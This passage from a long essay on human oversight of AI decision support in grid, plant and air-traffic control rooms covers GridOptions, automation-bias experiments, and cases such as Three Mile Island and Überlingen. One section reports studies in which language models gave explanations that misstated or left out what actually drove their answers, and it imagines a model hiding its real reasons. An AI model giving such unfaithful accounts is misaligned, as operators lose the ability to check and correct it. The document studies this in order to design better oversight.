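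Formal argumentation, the approach that Leofante and colleagues favour, represents a dispute as a set of arguments that attack one another. Here the argument for the plan is "the flow stays below the limit because the wind is at 600 MW". The operator's argument, "the meter shows 780 MW", attacks it. An argument stands if every attack on it fails. Nothing attacks the operator's argument, so it stands and the argument for the plan fails. If a technician then shows that the meter is faulty, this third argument defeats the operator's, and the argument for the plan stands again. An attack can contradict a premise, as the meter reading does, or it can remove the reason to believe the premise without giving another value, as the news that the forecast feed froze at noon does.

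In theory, formal argumentation is the most contestable form of explanation, since corrections take effect by design and the arguments form a record of the dispute. But someone has to translate the rules of a grid or plant into arguments and keep them up to date, and an operator who is short of time won't want to read a diagram of which arguments attack which. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* is a position paper whose worked example is a simple loan rule. Formal argumentation may be most useful out of the operator's view, where it can determine which plans an objection rules out.

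The newest form of explanation is a language model's account of a result that conventional physics software has calculated. Picault and Goubet's grid-study agents work this way, and *Co-Simulation Meets AI* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a generative model for use inside grid control rooms. The solver makes the arithmetic trustworthy, but it does not check its inputs against the weather. If the language model enters 600 MW of wind, the solver will correctly calculate a result of 940 MW from that figure, even if the figure is wrong. The language model can also give the solver the wrong case or misreport the result. The operator should therefore see the solver's inputs and outputs next to the model's prose, and ordinary software should copy them directly from the run. The operator can then change 600 MW to 780 MW and run the solver again.

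### GridOptions

GridOptions, the decision-support tool in the control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT, comes close to evaluative AI in daily use. It deals with overloads that TenneT expects the next day. Operators can relieve these by changing how lines connect inside substations, which redirects power and costs far less than paying power plants to change their output. But there are too many possible combinations for people to search. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covered part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations.

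The software calculates the flows for all permitted configurations in a simplified model, then builds schedules for the day and keeps about 20 to 30 that differ in useful ways. Simple schedules often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. Operators see the schedules in a table that shows, for each hour, the highest line loading in normal operation and after the worst single fault, the number of substations to change, and the number of connections to open. Yellow and red mark hours that exceed warning thresholds. Operators can sort and filter the table, open the result for every fault in a given hour, and look at drawings of the switches they would have to operate. They make the final choice and may use information the software did not have.

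In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of schedules instead of new ones every day, because the calculation took too long and operators had to understand each unfamiliar schedule thoroughly before using it. TenneT planned to update the shortlist about once a month, after going through new schedules with the operators. The software still calculated the flows for each day. This approach passes the third test because operators do most of the checking long before they need the result. The work also takes place the evening before, when an hour's wait is acceptable.

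The tool also gives operators a fairly independent check. The line loadings on the screen come from the simulator that operators already use for other work, so they do not depend on the optimisation software. But they do depend on the same forecasts, so if 600 MW of wind is forecast and 780 MW arrives, the simulated loadings will be wrong too. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that forecast data are usually flawed and suggest evaluating the schedules against real-time data as a later improvement.

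The operator can see only some of the premises. The table shows what happens under the forecast, but it gives no limits such as "valid while wind stays below 720 MW". The operator can see from a loading of 94% that little spare capacity is left, but not which change in the weather would use it up.

GridOptions fails the fourth test. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded step by step how operators work with it. Only the first choice, which day and forecast version to load, affects the data on later screens. The other steps select views of existing results. An operator who doesn't believe the wind forecast can load another version or pick a more cautious schedule, but can't enter 780 MW and see what changes.

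An operator using the first version of GridOptions could understand every step and still be unable to correct a premise. The opacity of AI was not the cause, because this version had no neural network. It used exhaustive calculation, random sampling and a standard shortest-path method, all of which its developers have published. Instead of a more transparent model, the operator needed a field to type in and enough computing power to recalculate.

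On the fifth test, the monthly review gives operators a regular chance to object to a schedule, but the published descriptions do not mention any record of individual disputes.

All eight senior operators who used the tool took part in the 2025 evaluation and completed the set tasks, some with help. The three who also rated the tool's usability gave it high marks. Their trust in AI was moderate, at 69 out of 100. Viebahn and colleagues point out that the tests included no case in which the tool offered a poor schedule. The results therefore show that operators can navigate the evidence, but not whether they would use it to catch a mistake.

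A proposed successor to GridOptions would let operators direct the software's search and test its plans. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observe that information in GridOptions flows only from the software to the operator. They watched operators at work in TenneT's control room, asked them to think aloud, and designed a different way for operators and software to work together at each stage of planning. A day ahead, when forecasts disagree, the operator would pick two, request schedules for each and have the software test each set against the other forecast. In the wind example, the software would test the plan for 600 MW at 780 MW. Later in the process, the operator could fix the configuration of one substation and ask for the best arrangement of the rest. After an unexpected outage, the operator would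 limit the search to one region and to less than five minutes.

This would meet the fourth test for forecasts and substation configuration, which are probably the premises operators dispute most. So far it is a screen design, and Koster and colleagues call it a first step. It also adds work, because each correction produces a new set of results, and their prototype has a whole panel for tracking them.

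### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Language models can generate fluent explanations of a recommendation in whatever detail the operator wants, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. Leofante and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's true reasoning.

Two 2025 studies by Anthropic researchers show that a model's explanation of an answer can differ from how it reached that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in school. That method would also have given the right answer, but it wasn't the one the model had used.

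In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of a faithful one. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better or worse, but an operator still can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation leaves out something that changed the answer.

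In a control room, a model might recommend a plan because a remark in last week's shift log said it had worked well, then write an explanation that discusses line loadings and never mentions the log. Al-Refai and colleagues want designers of AI agents for critical systems to distinguish explanations that give testable evidence from narratives that merely rationalise an outcome, and to keep a record of assumptions and of the tools an agent used.

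Checkable premises help even when the narrative is unfaithful, because the operator needs to know whether the plan is safe, and the model's real reasons don't settle that. If the wind is below 720 MW and the formula holds, the line will stay within its limit, however the model came to propose the plan. At 780 MW the plan is unsafe, even if the explanation describes the model's reasoning accurately. Because explanation and justification are distinct, an unfaithful explanation can accompany a sound justification, provided that something other than the model confirms the justification.

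Corrections also let operators catch some unfaithful reasons. If the model presents the wind forecast as the basis of its plan, but the plan stays the same when the operator changes the forecast from 600 MW to 780 MW, then either the plan did not depend on the forecast or the system failed to apply the correction. In both cases, the operator has good grounds for rejecting the plan.

This protection does not cover unstated premises. A model that picked a plan for the wrong reason can list three true premises and omit a fourth that is false, for instance that a switch works by remote control when someone would have to drive out to it. Every premise on the list would pass the operator's check. The model should therefore not decide which premises to list. Engineers can specify in advance which premises each type of action requires, and ordinary software can fill in the values from the solver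 and the plant's records. For a switching plan, the required premises might include the wind output, the lines under repair and the switches that need a person on site. The software would hold back any plan with a missing entry.

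## Do operators catch wrong advice, and do explanations help?

Showing operators the premises behind a recommendation protects a grid only if they check those premises against the instruments. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people who work with a usually reliable aid often don't make such checks. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the aid gives no warning, despite other available evidence. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* uses "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice. A utility has to watch for both, because operators who rejected all advice would never be misled by it but would get no benefit from the system.

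Much of the early work came from aviation. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator whose automation sometimes failed. The pilots made errors of omission, missing a problem because the automation had not alerted them to it, and errors of commission, following a wrong instruction. FirstEnergy's operators made an error of omission in 2003 when they took their silent alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Skitka and Mosier then gave students a simulated flight task and gave some of them a highly reliable aid. The students without the aid monitored better. Those with it followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, all accurate, contradicted it.

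### Worse on average, but possibly still a safeguard

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, while tasks such as writing tended to show gains. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference.

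The experiments date from before 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. On many tasks, the human is now more likely to perform worse than the AI, and under this pattern that makes a loss on average more likely.

But an average over all decisions is a poor measure of a safeguard. Suppose an AI system at a waterworks makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them right. The operator catches 20 of the 50 wrong ones but also replaces 60 good recommendations with worse ones. That leaves 910 good decisions, 40 fewer than the AI system would have made alone. If the 60 mistakes each wasted a little electricity and one of the 20 catches stopped a reservoir from overflowing, the utility should still want the operator there. It therefore needs to know what share of the wrong recommendations operators catch and how much harm the caught ones would have done, which few control-room studies measure.

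### A simulated chemical plant

One of the most comprehensive control-room experiments used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. A team working with universities in Turin and Dublin asked 47 chemical engineering graduate students to handle three faults, such as a failed pressure controller on the methanol tank, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had the operating procedures on screen. About half also had an AI system that predicted the failure before the alarm, identified its root cause, gave a shortened procedure, and suggested an exact control setting. The system displayed this setting only if it fell within a range calculated by a separate probabilistic model.

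The students with AI support reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster, kept closer to the prescribed actions and had fewer alarms. They also reported a lower workload. Yet the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups, and the AI group scored lower on awareness of the situation. (The researchers' conclusion speaks of increased awareness, but their own comparison of the groups points the other way.)

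The advantage shrank in the hardest session, when the students had to keep adjusting the cooling while handling a flood of alarms. The AI group became less accurate and reported a higher workload, and following the advice precisely had become demanding in itself.

The researchers designed the AI system's suggestions to be close to optimal, so the results show how good advice affects inexperienced people but not whether they would have noticed bad advice. The lower awareness is still a warning, because someone who has lost track of the plant has little to check a wrong suggestion against. Eye tracking showed that some students looked only at the AI's suggestions, some looked only at the procedures, and a few compared the two. Students with more industry experience tended to prefer the procedures.

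*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a wider comparison on a simulated formaldehyde plant, with four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students (average age 25). The support ranged from a baseline with unpruned, unprioritised alarms to AI decision support. This kind of comparison is useful to a utility because tidier alarms and on-screen procedures may deliver part of the benefit of AI support without adding a source of wrong advice.

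### When the highlighting fails

In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues gave 192 participants in an air traffic simulation one or both of two kinds of automation. One highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, and left the participant to separate them. The other resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once, and the table compares how many participants missed the failure.

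| Automation provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving | Resolving | The baseline for the other rows |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points more |

When only conflict resolution failed, the highlighting still marked the conflict, and participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlighting. When the highlighting failed, they did much worse. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants had relied on it too heavily to direct their attention.

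By these figures, adding highlighting to a system that resolves conflicts reduces missed failures by 8 points when only the resolving fails, but increases them by 15 when both fail. Highlighting therefore helps overall only if joint failures make up less than about a third of these cases (8 ÷ 23). The exact threshold would differ in a real control room, but the reasoning applies to any pair of aids. At the waterworks, for example, the stuck level sensor could cause errors in both an AI system that sorts the alarms and another that sets the pumps.

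The degree of automation also affects how quickly operators recover when it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 undergraduates controlled simulated traffic, half of them with more automation than the other half. The students with more automation were slower to fix the conflicts it missed.

### Rare errors, hard tasks and little time

Checking takes effort, and most checks find nothing. *Transparent Automated Advice* describes models in which how much people examine a source of information depends on what they expect to gain and how much effort it takes. If an operator needs two minutes to check a recommendation and one in ten is wrong, finding an error takes 20 minutes of checking on average. If one in 500 is wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours. An operator with other work to do will start to skip checks, and nothing will go wrong for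 months.

Most laboratory aids are wrong far more often than that. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice improved their accuracy and incorrect advice reduced it. In the model that best fitted their decisions, people need more evidence to give an answer that contradicts the advice, but they still look at the aircraft. That is better than blind acceptance, though these participants had good reason to keep looking because the aid was wrong about one time in ten.

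Badea, de Rooij and colleagues (2025), in *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control*, explored adding fictional aircraft to the traffic to keep controllers of a highly automated sector vigilant. A utility could similarly plant wrong recommendations for operators to catch, as buyers can do in a seeded-fault trial. On a live system, however, this would face Bainbridge's objection that people stop trusting equipment that someone has made to fail on purpose.

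The effect of advice also depends on how difficult the task is. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a reliable aid made people more accurate on a difficult task than having no aid, but an unreliable one did not. On an easy task, neither made a measurable difference to accuracy. Operators will want advice most on hard problems, where they are also least able to recognise a bad answer.

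Time pressure limits how much operators can check. Koster and colleagues found that in TenneT's control room, uncertainty falls and time pressure rises as the moment of action approaches. An operator has time to examine a plan a day ahead, when the weather may still change, but hardly any time ten minutes ahead, when the weather is known. The same operator can therefore be good at catching errors in tomorrow's switching plan and poor at catching them in an urgent recommendation for an overloaded line.

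Tests run in calm conditions don't show how operators handle a tool's advice under stress. In a test of GridOptions, the three operators who rated the workload of using the tool put it close to zero. Viebahn and colleagues, who ran the test, note that a higher workload or more stress could have led to different results.

### The hundredth recommendation

Most experiments end before participants have had time to get used to the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice published from January 2023 to June 2026. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, as many as an operator might make in one shift. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or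 lasted after the advice was removed.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that such trials should separate. The table illustrates them with invented figures for a control room and assumes that nothing else changes during the year.

| Operators' experience of the AI system | Good decisions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% | |
| Are using it for the first time | 90% | Immediate effect: +10 points |
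| Have used it for a year | 84% | Habituation effect: 84 − 90 = −6 points |
| Have just lost it after a year | 74% | Skilling effect: 74 − 80 = −6 points |

The global effect is the difference between using the system for a year and never having had it, here 84 − 80 = +4 points. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. Based on a short trial, the utility would expect a gain of about 10 points, but after a year the gain would be four. The skilling effect is the loss of skill that AI-off drills are meant to prevent. The immediate effect can also be negative and the habituation effect positive, with operators doing worse at first and better once they have learned when to trust the system. More training before the launch would help in that case, whereas a benefit that fades calls for refresher training later.

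A common design hides these changes. In 52 of the trials, researchers randomly assigned individual decisions to have advice or not, so participants never got used to having it all the time. Wang and Baiocchi show the consequence with a simple model of growing automation bias. With invented numbers, it might read:

*chance of agreeing with the advice = 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.20 × S*

Here 0.60 is how often people would agree with the AI without seeing its advice, and 0.15 is how much seeing it for the first time raises agreement. *S* measures past exposure, from 0 for a new user to 1 for someone who has had advice on every decision for a long time. A new user agrees 75% of the time and a long-term user 95%. In a trial that shows advice on half the decisions, *S* settles around 0.5 and agreement around 85%.

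In this model, people agree equally often with right and wrong advice, so new users reject 25% of wrong recommendations, trial participants 15% and long-term users only 5%. If the choice is between two options and the AI is right 95% of the time, average accuracy still rises, from 72.5% for new users to 90.5% for long-term users. A manager who tracked only the average would see improvement and miss that operators had almost stopped catching errors.

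Real operators may instead tire of false alarms and ignore the system, or learn from experience where it goes wrong. Wang and Baiocchi model both possibilities, but their review counts trial designs and doesn't pool the trials' results, so it can't show which pattern is most common. They propose a trial in which some people always have advice, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. With five time periods, this takes at least ten people, and only eight operators used GridOptions. A single control room will usually have to test the same operators after a week, three months and a year instead.

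### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

Explanations can make an AI's advice more convincing without helping people notice its mistakes. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further, because people became more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

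Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can help people reject wrong advice. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check than solving the maze themselves. When the maze was easy, the explanation made little difference. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who reviewed the literature that year, argue that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In many of the tasks researchers had used, explanations couldn't do this. For example, highlighting the words that made a review seem positive doesn't prove that the reviewer liked the product.

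By this reasoning, the note "valid while wind stays below 720 MW" should help operators, because they can refute it with one look at a meter. A fluent paragraph about wind, load and past experience may only reassure them. This is a prediction, since nobody appears to have run the maze experiment with grid operators and switching plans.

Recent studies with air traffic controllers are consistent with this but do not prove it. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested 11 experts averaging 15 years of operational experience and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed how to separate aircraft on conflicting courses. One display showed only the solution and the instructions to give. Another added heat maps of the good and bad routes the algorithm had explored, so a controller could see, for example,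 that one aircraft could safely keep its course while another had to turn left. With the heat maps, recordings of brain activity indicated a lower workload, and both groups were more willing to use the system.

Those results concern comfort and acceptance. Heat maps show the alternatives, so they may well help a controller reject a poor solution, but they can also make a controller more willing to use a wrong one. Cartocci and colleagues also cite earlier research in which controllers valued explanations mainly when they disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When they agreed with it, explanations were often unnecessary and could add to their workload. That is a reason to show, with every recommendation, the one or two limits that matter, and to give the rest of the explanation only to operators who ask.

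Air traffic controllers in a British project used explanations to find fault with the AI. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked them to comment while watching two programs, Hawk and Falcon, control simulated traffic. For any aircraft, the display marked which others the program had taken into account in its decision. The controllers saw that Hawk was treating one aircraft as a concern because it was catching up with another at 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that speed it takes 25 minutes to close five nautical miles, the minimum separation. The controllers could diagnose an overcautious rule without knowing anything about the program's code because the display used a concept from their own work.

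Falcon plans for all the aircraft at once and displayed its complete plans, which the controllers appreciated but found "a lot to interpret". The findings are preliminary, and the controllers were looking for mistakes because Procter and colleagues had asked them to comment on the programs' behaviour. A controller who is also handling traffic would have less attention to spare. Even so, the study is a good model for choosing what to display, because the researchers talked with controllers first and picked information that reflects how controllers already work.

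### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people form an opinion before they can rely on the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in an experiment with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with a healthier one. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. But people rated the designs that helped them most the lowest, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

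Operators who dislike a delay can get around it, for instance by entering any answer to unlock the advice. The delay also uses up available time. In the example of the overloaded line, the operator needs 12 of the 15 minutes to notice the bad advice, check it and arrange another remedy. Working out an independent answer first would add four minutes, bringing the total to 16, and the line would stay overloaded for too long. An operator who has already thought of a remedy can skip that step later, but that saves only one minute.

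Deciding before seeing the advice therefore suits decisions with hours to spare. An operator planning tomorrow's grid could choose a schedule and then compare it with the software's. Under time pressure, the software could instead ask for one relevant judgement before showing its advice, such as whether wind output is above or below the forecast, but operators should be able to press stop without answering.

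### From students to operators

Operators may be better or worse than students in a laboratory at catching wrong advice. Operators know their plant and can sense which readings are odd, so they should catch errors that a student would miss. But students know that someone is watching, work for no more than an hour or two, and often meet a failure in that time. An operator may go months without a failure, then face one at the end of a night shift with three other jobs to do. It is hard to say which difference has the larger effect, and it probably varies with the kind of error. Experience should help most when the advice looks absurd to an expert, and least when it is plausible but rests on one false reading.

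Experts are not immune to these errors. Mosier and Skitka's pilots were professionals, and they made both kinds. The heat maps reduced the workload of experts and students alike, although the students thought the AI affected their performance more. The direction of the main effects seems safe to carry over from the laboratory: people miss more when an aid they rely on gives no alert, and explanations protect them mainly when the advice is easy to check. The percentages don't carry over. A utility can use a figure such as Bowden and colleagues' 42 points to decide what to test for, but it has to test its own operators to learn how large the effect is for them.

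Office tasks such as judging product reviews are even less like operators' work, because they lack the quick feedback that operators get from the physical process. Operators should learn from that feedback where the AI goes wrong, provided it goes wrong often enough and the harm shows up soon after the decision.

### Green's objection

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, yet the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the algorithm then does harm, that official takes the blame, and the people who chose the algorithm don't have to defend it. On this view, a human in the loop can be worse than none, because without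 one the agency would have to show that the algorithm was good enough by itself.

Green wrote about decisions such as bail and welfare, but the argument applies easily to a utility. A vendor whose system gives bad advice once in 500 recommendations may call this error rate acceptable because an operator reviews each recommendation. If the operators have stopped checking, the utility is effectively running the system unsupervised, which it would have refused to do.

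Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily, but argue that its design decides whether it works. They distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires them to notice bad outputs, and synergy requires them to rely on the AI exactly when it is right, so that the two together perform better than either alone. They also divide the work among operators, who deal with single outputs in real time; engineers, who look for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained; and compliance staff, who check that the system meets its legal and contractual obligations.

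The experiments support much of this. Bowden and colleagues changed how many people missed a failure by changing what was on the screen, and Buçinca's team reduced misuse by changing the order of events. Dividing the work also helps with rare errors, because an engineer who reviews a month of recommendations can find an error pattern that no single operator would see twice.

But Green's main point holds even if this reply is right. If the design determines whether oversight works, an operator's presence alone is no evidence of safety, and somebody has to show that the particular design works. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. For a utility, this means leaving the operator out of the safety calculation until it has measured how many wrong recommendations its operators catch. If the calculation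 assumes that they catch 95% and they catch only 50%, ten times as many wrong recommendations reach the plant as the utility planned for.

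## When should the machine, not the operator, have the last word?

If a utility lets its operators override every machine decision, they can override correct ones. In most control-room work this mistake wastes some fuel or time, but in a few processes it can wreck the plant. There is a good case for giving the machine the final decision in those processes.

### Twenty seconds in Spain

A power grid must balance generation and demand from moment to moment. When generation suddenly falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and if it drops too far, more power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which lowers the frequency further. Automatic load shedding can stop this decline. Relays measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers at thresholds engineers have set, without waiting for anyone's approval.

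The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 developed too fast for operators to shed load by hand. According to slides by the research institute EPRI (2025), southern Spain lost 2.2 gigawatts of generation between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Automatic load shedding began at 12:33:19 (Modern Power Systems, *Six months after the Iberian blackout*), and two seconds later the lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Spanish operators had about 20 seconds to notice the problem, check it and choose which customers to cut off, whereas FirstEnergy's supervisor in Ohio had about 20 minutes to shed load by hand.

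People can still control such a process, but only before and after the event. Engineers choose the thresholds and the order in which customers lose power, and operators restore the supply. Requiring an operator's approval during the event would only disable the protection.

### Three Mile Island: an override that caused the damage

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the water supply to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within about 12 seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping.

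The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), published eight days after the Three Mile Island accident, gives a preliminary chronology. Two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling system started automatically and pumped water into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later, the operators switched off one of its pumps, and six minutes after that they switched off a second. They soon restarted a pump, but for long periods they ran the system at less than a tenth of its full flow or not at all. The water level fell below the top of the reactor core, leaving much of the core uncovered and severely damaged. If the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, the core would have survived, even with a valve stuck open.

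The operators acted as they did because their training had taught them never to let the circuit fill completely, and a gauge showed the water level rising fast. But the gauge measured the level in only one tank, and steam elsewhere in the circuit made the reading misleading. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The falling pressure pointed to a leak, but more than 100 alarms were going off, and the operators believed the gauge and the light.

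In its bulletin the NRC told plants with reactors of the same make to ensure that operators "do not override automatic actions of engineered safety features". Once low pressure had started the emergency cooling, operators had to leave it on until one of two conditions was met. Either a second cooling system had taken over and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes, or the emergency cooling had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point at that pressure. If the margin then fell below 50 °F, operators had to switch the cooling back on.

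The flat ban lasted 16 days, until the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception on 21 April for cases in which continued automatic operation would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel. The NRC still restricted operators' power to remove protection, but the same bulletin strengthened their power to add it. It told plants to train operators to shut the reactor down promptly by hand after certain faults, such as a loss of feedwater.

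The operators at Three Mile Island also took useful steps that the automation had not. Eight minutes into the accident they opened valves that had been blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, and after more than two hours they closed off the leak. The accident is a strong argument against letting operators switch off emergency cooling on a hunch, but a weak one for removing them from the control room.

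### Überlingen: two authorities, one collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a working collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The TCAS units in two approaching aircraft exchange signals and, about 35 seconds before a predicted collision at cruising height, issue coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

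The BFU's official German *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb in the Tupolev and a command to descend in the Boeing. The Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot objected that the device said "climb", and the commander answered that the controller was "guiding us down". Both aircraft descended until they collided.

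The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that each crew was following its own airline's procedures. The Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions "the most important tool" and TCAS an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator taught its crews to follow TCAS even when it contradicted the controller. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could be read as supporting either procedure. Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

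If both crews had put the controller first, the Boeing would have held its altitude while the Tupolev descended, and they might have missed each other. Having the crews follow different rules was more dangerous than having both follow either one. But TCAS is the better choice for the final seconds because it coordinates both aircraft, while the controller in Zurich did not know which advisories TCAS had issued to either crew. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not take in the message.

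Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS regardless of what the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted tighter rules in March 2003, which took effect that November. The European version, reproduced in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advice immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", and until then is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, stresses that the rule also applies in clear weather, so a crew that thinks it can see the other aircraft must still comply.

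These rules rank TCAS above the controller, but the pilot still flies the aircraft and may disregard TCAS advice if following it would endanger the aircraft. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves pilots responsible for taking whatever action best averts a collision.

In practice, operators often don't follow the machine even when the rules give it the last word. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski of Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, analyses radar data from nine million flight hours and reports that crews followed only 38% of TCAS instructions properly. In 34% of cases they moved in the opposite direction, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!* by IFATCA, the controllers' federation. Results were much better 12 seconds after the instruction, but crews were still flying almost a third of the instructions incorrectly. Airbus offers an autopilot function that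 helps crews follow the instructions, and a newer version of TCAS can reverse its advice in more situations where one aircraft follows the other up or down. A utility that gives a machine priority should therefore expect to train operators to follow it and to check whether they do.

### Better machines and better design

Load-shedding relays, emergency cooling and TCAS follow fixed rules that engineers can test thoroughly. A newer argument is that systems that learn should have the last word because they have become better at the work than people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Choosing which power plants to run or which lines to switch is also an optimisation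 problem. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller has already done better than operators working by hand.

The more often a machine is right, the more likely an operator who disagrees with it is wrong. In the experiments that Vaccaro's team pooled, people tended to worsen an AI's results when the AI was better than they were.

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Michael Santoro, who teaches business ethics, argues that designers should prevent errors rather than rely on people to catch them at the last minute. Late human intervention, he says, is often too slow and inconsistent, and the people who intervene often share the biases and knowledge gaps that the system was supposed to correct. He gives the example of emergency responders who judge whether a white van is suspicious from how, where and when it is driven. If such cues are regular enough to guide people,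 he says, designers can build them into the model. Westerbeck and colleagues did much the same on the grid when they turned operators' objections into constraints for the software.

This approach works for knowledge that someone has already put into words. It would not have helped FirstEnergy, where the best evidence of trouble came in phone calls from a neighbouring utility and a nuclear plant. An operator may know that a repair crew is still inside a pipe that the AI system is about to fill. No sensor reports that, and the designers may never have thought of it. Santoro himself wants managers to keep watching results for unintended consequences.

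Machines also fail when events fall outside their designers' assumptions. The load shedding in Spain worked as designed but could not stop the blackout, because the main problem was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers corrects low frequency, but it can also push voltage higher because lightly loaded lines raise it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in a truly new situation an AI system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. A model's score on familiar problems is a poor guide to how it will behave in such a situation.

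But a machine's failure doesn't show that a person would have done better. No Spanish operator could have fixed the voltage in those 20 seconds. An expert panel traced the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the European grid operators' association. Most of these were problems of design and preparation, as Santoro would expect. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information make people's decisions worse in a crisis, which is also when the machine is least reliable.

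### Four modes of oversight

A utility can divide the work between people and machines differently for different kinds of decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways to do this in a proposal they call "bounded autonomy."

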